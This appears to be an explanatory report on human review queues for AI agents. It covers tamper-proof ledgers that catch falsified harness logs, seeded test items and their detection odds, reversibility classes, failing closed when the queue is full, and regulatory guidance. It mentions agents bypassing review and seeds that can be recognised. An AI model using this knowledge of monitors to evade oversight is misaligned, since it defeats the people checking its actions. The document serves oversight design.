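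Dai and colleagues tested an independent count. Their system recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed, in a ledger that the harness couldn't alter. They compared the ledger with the harness's log, looking for events missing from the log and for log entries that matched no event. This caught all 28 falsified logs that had passed hash verification. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs, though it found SWE-agent's missing tool calls in 15 of them.

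When an agent acts on other companies' servers, its owner may have no independent count of its actions. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it handles and publish it, encrypted, in a public log. The agent couldn't forge or alter these receipts, but the log's operator could return only ten of twenty, and those ten would pass every check. Figuera also acknowledges that no services had adopted the system, and that an empty log could mean the agent did nothing or acted somewhere that doesn't issue receipts. Regular heartbeat receipts might help tell these two cases apart.

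Even a good server count has limits. If an agent and an employee share an account, the employee may have sent the email that has no matching review. One approved script may also change a thousand records while the server counts a single command, so the server should count the changes that could cause harm, such as each changed bank account.

### Seeded test items

A company can also place known requests in the queue and see whether they arrive. Suppose the queue loses a share p of all items at random. A seeded item survives with probability 1 − p, and all n seeded items survive with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of losing at least one, and so detecting the problem, is

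1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance of detection, (1 − p)^n must be ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small. The table also shows how much time the seeds take from the team that spends 1.5 minutes on each request, if the company adds two seeds an hour during an eight-hour day.

| Share lost | Seeds needed | Reviewing time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.5 hours | 4 |
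| 1% | 299 | 7.5 hours | 19 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 hours | 187 |

Seeds are good for finding large losses but very slow at finding small ones. Adding two seeds an hour to the queue also raises the team's load factor from 0.8 to 0.85 and the average time to a decision from 7.5 minutes to 10. If the company only wants to know whether items arrive, software can remove each seed when it reaches the reviewers' list. This saves the reviewers time, but the test no longer shows whether anyone would have opened the seed.

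The formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be lost, which is often false. The team in the earlier example loses 5% of its requests over a week, nearly all in one bad hour. According to the formula, 59 seeds should detect this about 95% of the time. If the team adds all 59 during ordinary hours, when the queue loses only 0.23% of items, the chance is 13%. The team can improve this by adding seeds in proportion to traffic. With one seed for about every 23 requests, around five fall in the bad hour, and there is a 98% chance that at least one is lost. However, those five also take up space in the queue when it is most scarce.

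Losses may also depend on the kind of request. Suppose one request in a hundred goes to a team that no longer exists. A single seed sent to that team would reveal the problem, but any number sent to other teams would not. A company should therefore send at least one seed along every route and for every type of action. At the VA, a test order for each location in the drop-down list would probably have exposed the faulty ones before any patient depended on them.

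Shaw also warns against reading too much into a result of zero. The log contained all 125,112 decisions that the service returned in the 70 runs. If these were independent trials, the true loss rate would be below about 1 in 42,000, with 95% confidence. But losses are likely only in the fraction of a second around a fault, so the trials to count are the faults, and most types had only five. By the formula above, five crashes without a loss are still consistent with losses in up to 45% of crashes.

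Seeds also mislead if people or software can recognise them. If every seed comes from an account called "test-agent", reviewers may take special care with them, or a filter may send them down a route that works better than the normal one. Dai and colleagues had a similar problem with the logs they altered. They showed a strong AI model the original and altered copies side by side, and revised their method over five rounds until the model could no longer pick the altered one more often than chance. A company could test its seeds similarly, by mixing them with real requests and asking an experienced reviewer to pick them out.

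### Finding approvals that nobody read

None of the counting methods can detect a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. If 60 requests arrive and the reviewer clicks "approve" 60 times, the sequence has no gaps, every action has a valid receipt, and the day's count matches. Seeds can reveal this if someone has decided beforehand what the right answer is. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands worked this way.

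The company needs a fair number of such seeds to estimate how often its team catches dangerous requests. If reviewers refuse 20 of 50 dangerous seeds, the estimate is 40%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Even that range is precise enough to show that the team misses a large share of dangerous requests. Some seeds should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

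A dangerous seed must not run, even if a reviewer approves it. The server can keep a private list of seed numbers and block those seeds from running, as long as reviewers and agents can't see the list.

Someone has to examine a sample of the real discarded requests to find out what they contained, because seeds can't show this. U.S. Bank did this with the alerts just outside its caps.

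## Which response is safe for which action

Once a company can count the actions that nobody reviewed, it can ask which of them should have waited for a decision. Some actions can do so little harm that they aren't worth delaying.

### When a review is worth the wait

Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action, and H the harm in dollars. Without a review, the expected loss is qH. With one, it falls to q(1 − d)H, because some harmful actions still get through. The difference is what the review is worth, so the action should wait when

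q × d × H > cost of delay

The cost of delay here includes the reviewer's time and the useful actions that reviewers refuse by mistake.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $100,000. A review is then worth $13.60 at the 13.6% detection rate of the people in Anthropic's experiment, and $89 at the classifier's 89%. If each hour of waiting costs $20, a review justifies a wait of about 41 minutes at the lower rate and almost four and a half hours at the higher one. At either rate, a review is worth the half-hour wait in a full queue of 20 requests but not the 50-hour wait in a full queue of 2,000.

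A human review is worth much less if a machine has already checked the action. In the same experiment, adding human reviewers to the classifier raised the detection rate by only 0.57 percentage points, which makes the extra review worth 57 cents. Human review may be worth far more for an action like deleting "orders_old", where the command doesn't look dangerous.

When the queue is full, each review takes time away from another request, so the team should compare what reviews are worth per minute. A review worth $89 that takes half an hour yields about $3 a minute, while one worth $13.60 that takes a minute and a half yields about $9 a minute, so the team should do the shorter one first. The other action still shouldn't run unreviewed unless delaying it costs more than $89.

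### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $100. That is reasonable for a large company that takes thousands of such risks, but not for a small one that a single loss would bankrupt, or for an action that could kill someone. For such irreversible harm, the formula gives only a minimum value for the review. If the company can undo the action for $200, H is $200 and the review is worth between 3 and 18 cents.

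Nobody knows q exactly either. After 1,000 actions without a harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the review valued at $89 would then be worth $267. The rate also changes over time. In the earlier example of a bad hour, the share of harmful requests rose from 1% to 10% just as the queue overflowed. A company that uses the same q all week will undervalue reviews during hours like that.

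The people harmed by an agent's mistake may also be different from those affected by the delay. If an agent sends a patient's medical file to the wrong address, the patient bears much of the loss. A company that counts only its own losses will set H too low, which favours sending the email without review.

### Sorting actions by undo and delay

Nobody can estimate q, d and H for every request while the queue is filling up, but a company can decide in advance whether it could undo each type of action and whether delaying it would do harm.

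| Can the company undo it? | Does delay do harm? | Example | Response when the queue is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Rewriting an internal guide | Save the old version, let the edit run, and review a sample later |
| Yes | Yes | Blocking a suspicious network address | Let it run within limits set in advance, and tell someone |
| No | No | Deleting an old table that has no backup | Make the agent wait, or refuse with an error |
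| No | Yes | Warning customers about a data breach | Send it to a reviewer with time reserved for urgent requests |

Whether delay does harm can depend on how long the queue takes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on autonomy in software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the time available is too short, the company must either authorise the action in advance or not automate it. The time needed should include the wait in the queue. An action that must happen within 20 minutes can go through a queue that takes 7.5 minutes, but not through one that takes half an hour.

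A finer scale comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?* It has five classes:

- R0 actions change nothing outside the agent, so the agent may act freely.
- R1 actions allow an exact restoration, so the agent may act and then notify someone.
- R2 actions allow compensation at a known cost, so the agent asks first or stays within an approved budget.
- R3 actions are hard to recover from, for instance because recovery depends on another person, so the agent asks every time.
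- R4 actions are irreversible, and the agent may never take them on its own authority.

A change can be undone exactly only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A change to a supplier's bank account number meets these conditions only until the next payment goes out. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same point about software, where restoring a local file doesn't retract a version the company has already released.

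Sometimes a company can redesign the task so that it is easier to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests postponing irreversible steps. The harness could let the agent enter the new bank details but hold all payments to that supplier until a reviewer has checked the change. It could also have the agent rename "orders_old" instead of deleting it, so the finance team's complaint at the end of the quarter would take a minute to resolve. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this can't recall a sent email.

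Undoing an action can do damage, and the risk grows while the record waits for review. If a record waits 50 hours, colleagues can build on the mistake for all that time. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the changes kept the later edit, but left the decision to a person when both edits affected the same line. Removing a table that an agent had created also removed a row added afterwards. When the test software couldn't save a copy before an edit, it withheld the edit, which is the right default.

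The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use, and compared their labels for 481 of them with the descriptions supplied with the tools. The labels and descriptions disagreed on the class of 118 tools and on whether 61 of them needed approval. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI help and agreed with the original label for only 75. When he disagreed, it was usually because he rated the tool's action as harder to undo. A company should therefore test whether it can reverse an action before letting it skip the queue.

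Sorting by reversibility may not shorten the queue, either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks. The rules would have required 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on reading versus writing. At about 1.6 requests per run, a team that clears 40 requests an hour could supervise 25 runs an hour. Requiring approval only for the most severe actions would have reduced the requests to 1,087, but it would have stopped only 9 of 29 actions linked to successful attacks, while the full rules would have stopped all 29. The 29 were a selected group, and 11 of them depended on treating web access as a way for data to leak, but the comparison still shows that a shorter queue can let more attacks through.

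### The case for failing closed

If a request needs a human decision and can't get one, the harness should normally not run the action. A rule flagged the request for human review, and a full queue is not evidence that the action is safe without it.

Holding an action also leaves more options open than letting it through. The agent can ask again in an hour, or its owner can cancel the task, but nobody can unsend a message. Failing closed removes an attacker's reason to flood the queue to get a harmful action through. It also makes the shortage of reviewers visible, because people complain when their work stops.

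Refusing requests can cost more than allowing them. In the example above, refusing 1,000 requests avoids one $100,000 loss but holds up 999 useful actions, so it saves money only if holding them up costs less than about $100 per action. A two-hour delay at $20 an hour costs $40, which is under that limit, but missing the deadline for a $500 discount is over it. If one request in 100 is harmful, as may happen during an incident, the limit rises to about $1,000.

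Several recent designs for agent systems favour caution. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, lists failing closed, escalating and narrowing the action among the acceptable responses when authority is missing. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an approval that times out leads to "Terminate or Hold", neither of which runs the action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets a deadline for each approval and applies a "safe default defined by policy" when it passes, so the company decides what is safe.

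### When stopping does damage

Stopping some actions is more dangerous than letting them run. Suppose an agent finds a leaked password and asks to cancel it. If a thief could do $1,000 of damage an hour with it, a half-hour wait costs $500. That is far more than the $89 that a careful review is worth, so under the decision rule the agent should cancel the password without waiting.

Stopping halfway can also do damage, as with the renamed database column. If an agent loses its approval after moving 60% of customer records to a new system, staff may bill some customers twice or not at all.

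Failing closed also lets anyone who can fill the queue stop everyone else's work. A faulty agent could do this by accident if it sent thousands of harmless requests. At a hospital, the resulting outage could do more harm than an unreviewed action.

These are good objections to a harness that stops every action whenever the queue is full. A company can answer most of them by preparing for the cases where stopping does harm.

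A team can start by choosing safe stopping points. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a US government catalogue also known as SP 800-53, includes a control for this. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* explains that a system should fail into a state chosen beforehand and preserve the information it needs to restart. For example, an agent moving customers between two systems could work in batches of 500, with one approval for the whole plan. If someone withdraws the approval or a later step needs another one, the agent finishes the current batch and stops, so both systems have an accurate list of who has moved. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* also describes alerting operators and telling them exactly what to do next, even if they should do nothing.

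The company can also authorise protective actions in advance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let a machine block a network address without approval if the block expires automatically and the number of blocks per hour is limited. Similarly, an agent could be allowed to cancel up to five leaked passwords an hour if it notifies the engineer on duty. Without the limit, a mistaken or hijacked agent could lock out the whole staff. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises making each standing permission revocable and tying it to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. It warns against permissions that cover every operation of a given type.

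The company can reserve reviewer time for urgent actions that still need a person. Suppose four urgent requests arrive each hour and go to the front of the queue, and reviews average a minute and a half. Under the simple model, each urgent request gets a decision in about three minutes, even when the reviewers are constantly busy. The queue must also keep a few places free, because priority doesn't help a request that can't enter the queue. A fixed list must define what counts as urgent. AWS warns against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent, since that content could influence the model's judgement.

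A separate allowance for each department keeps one faulty agent from filling the queue for everyone.

These preparations won't cover every emergency. If an unforeseen action is both urgent and irreversible and nobody answers, the harness may do harm whether it runs the action or blocks it. Failing closed is still the better default, because a company can usually list the few actions that are dangerous to delay but would struggle to list every action that is dangerous to run.

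### What official guidance requires

AU-5 is the control in SP 800-53 that most nearly applies to a full review queue. It covers failures of audit logging, including a log that has run out of space. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces the text. SP 800-53 assigns controls to three baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

| Part of AU-5 | What the organisation must do | Baselines |
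|---|---|---|
| Main control | Alert chosen people within a chosen time, and take any further actions it has chosen | All three |
| Enhancement 1 | Warn when the log reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity | High |
| Enhancement 2 | Send real-time alerts about chosen failures | High |
| Enhancement 3 | Reject or delay network traffic above a threshold | None |
| Enhancement 4 | Shut down fully or partly, or run with limited functions, unless another log is available | None |
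| Enhancement 5 | Provide another way to log | None |

The enhancements include refusing, delaying and degrading, but the baselines require only alerts and warnings. After the alert, an organisation may do nothing or overwrite its oldest records. NIST also accepts part of the objection to failing closed. In its discussion of the fourth enhancement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, it allows an organisation to decide that a failure isn't severe enough to justify completely shutting down the systems that support its core mission.

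AU-5 was written for records of events, so it doesn't determine what should happen to an action when the review queue is too full to accept its approval request. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* may eventually fill this gap. The project got this name in October 2026, after an executive order told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and its page then still listed guidance for single agents and groups of agents as planned work. Meanwhile, a company can borrow the idea of a capacity warning and alert a manager when its review queue is three quarters full.

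The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules on human oversight don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the obligations start on 2 August 2028. The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts most systems in use before these dates unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

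The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* says people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes disregarding or reversing its output and halting it "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. But the article doesn't limit reviewers' workload, set a deadline for reviews, or generally specify whether an action may run without review.

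Under the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the system must fail closed when the review queue is full. Because each match needs two checks, a team that can do 40 checks an hour can confirm at most 20 matches an hour. EU or national law may lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

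When no reviewer answers in time, AWS recommends a safe default, "typically blocking the operation". AWS also warns that on one of its services, an agent that waits for a reviewer in the wrong way stops answering health checks, and the service ends its session after 15 minutes. With a half-hour queue, the session would end before a reviewer reached the agent's request.

The advice doesn't give a maximum queue length, a suggested timeout, or a rule for requests that arrive when the queue is full. Two of AWS's guides also differ on whether small changes need approval. The guide on critical decisions recommends that one reviewer approve low-risk writes, while the guide on tiered oversight lets low-risk, reversible actions run without approval. For an agent that makes hundreds of small edits an hour, that difference alone could determine whether the queue overflows.

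The Australian report by Reid and colleagues comes closest to giving a rule for a full queue. It recommends setting a maximum load that each reviewer can sustain over a given period, for each level of risk. The company should track how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers.

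The report doesn't specify any numbers, which remedy should come first, or what happens to requests that arrive before the remedy takes effect. A company can find its own maximum review rate by adding test items to the queue. If reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous ones at 30 requests an hour and 50% at 45, the maximum is probably below 45, even if they could click through 60. The order of remedies largely depends on how fast they work, since a harness can pause agents in seconds but training a reviewer may take weeks.

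### A design for 1,000 actions an hour

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and its team can do 40 careful reviews an hour. The harness applies fixed rules and lets 978 of the actions run without approval because each one only reads data, can be undone with what the company has saved, or is a protective action authorised in advance. The other 22 need a human decision, and on average two of those are urgent.

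The reviewers also examine a random 10 of the 978 afterwards to check whether the rules sort actions correctly. That makes 32 reviews an hour, a load factor of 0.8. If all reviews share one queue, a decision takes 7.5 minutes on average.

The queue has 16 places for ordinary requests and four for urgent ones, which go to the front. An agent waits while its request is in the queue. When 12 ordinary requests are waiting, the harness alerts the manager. If all 16 ordinary places are full, the harness refuses the next ordinary request with an error and saves it under a number. The samples have their own list because no agent is waiting for them.

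Now the number of actions doubles, while samples stay at 10. The team needs to do 54 reviews an hour but can do only 40. Four reviews go to urgent requests and 10 to samples, which leaves 26 for the 40 ordinary requests. If two ordinary requests were already waiting, the 16 places fill in about an hour. The table ignores random variation.

| Per hour | Before | First hour after doubling | Each later hour |
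|---|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Run without approval | 978 | 1,956 | 1,956 |
| Urgent requests decided | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary requests decided | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| Added to those waiting | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Refused because the queue is full | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Samples reviewed afterwards | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Urgent requests still get an answer in about three minutes. An ordinary request that enters the queue waits about 37 minutes, because 16 others are ahead of it or under review and the team clears 26 an hour. None of the 14 refused actions runs, and the harness records each one as unreviewed.

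In every column, the number of actions proposed equals the total that ran without approval, were decided, joined the queue or were refused. The next morning's reconciliation can therefore account for every action. If it shows that a refused action ran on a server anyway, an agent has bypassed the review.

The alert goes out after about 43 minutes, 17 minutes before the first refusal. That gives the manager enough time to pause low-priority agents, but the paused agents must account for at least 14 of the 40 ordinary requests an hour. With the same mix of actions, the team can keep up with at most about 1,360 actions an hour. To handle 2,000 at the original load factor, it would need to do 68 reviews an hour.

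Cancelling the samples would cut the refusals from 14 an hour to four, but it would also remove the only human check on the 1,956 actions that skip the queue. In a short burst, the team could reasonably save the samples and review them later instead. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that sampling a well-limited set of actions catches more problems than approving each one at high volume, but nobody has tested this directly.

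Ten samples an hour are still very few. If one in 1,000 unapproved actions is harmful, about two harmful actions get through each hour after the doubling, up from one before, and reviewers checking the samples find one about every 100 hours. The design is acceptable only if the company can undo those actions or has limited the damage they can do.

If the overload lasts eight hours, 98 refused requests are on file and 14 more requests than usual are waiting. When the agents go back to 1,000 actions an hour, the team has eight reviews an hour to spare. Unless agents or their owners withdraw some of the requests, the team will need another 14 working hours to clear all 112.
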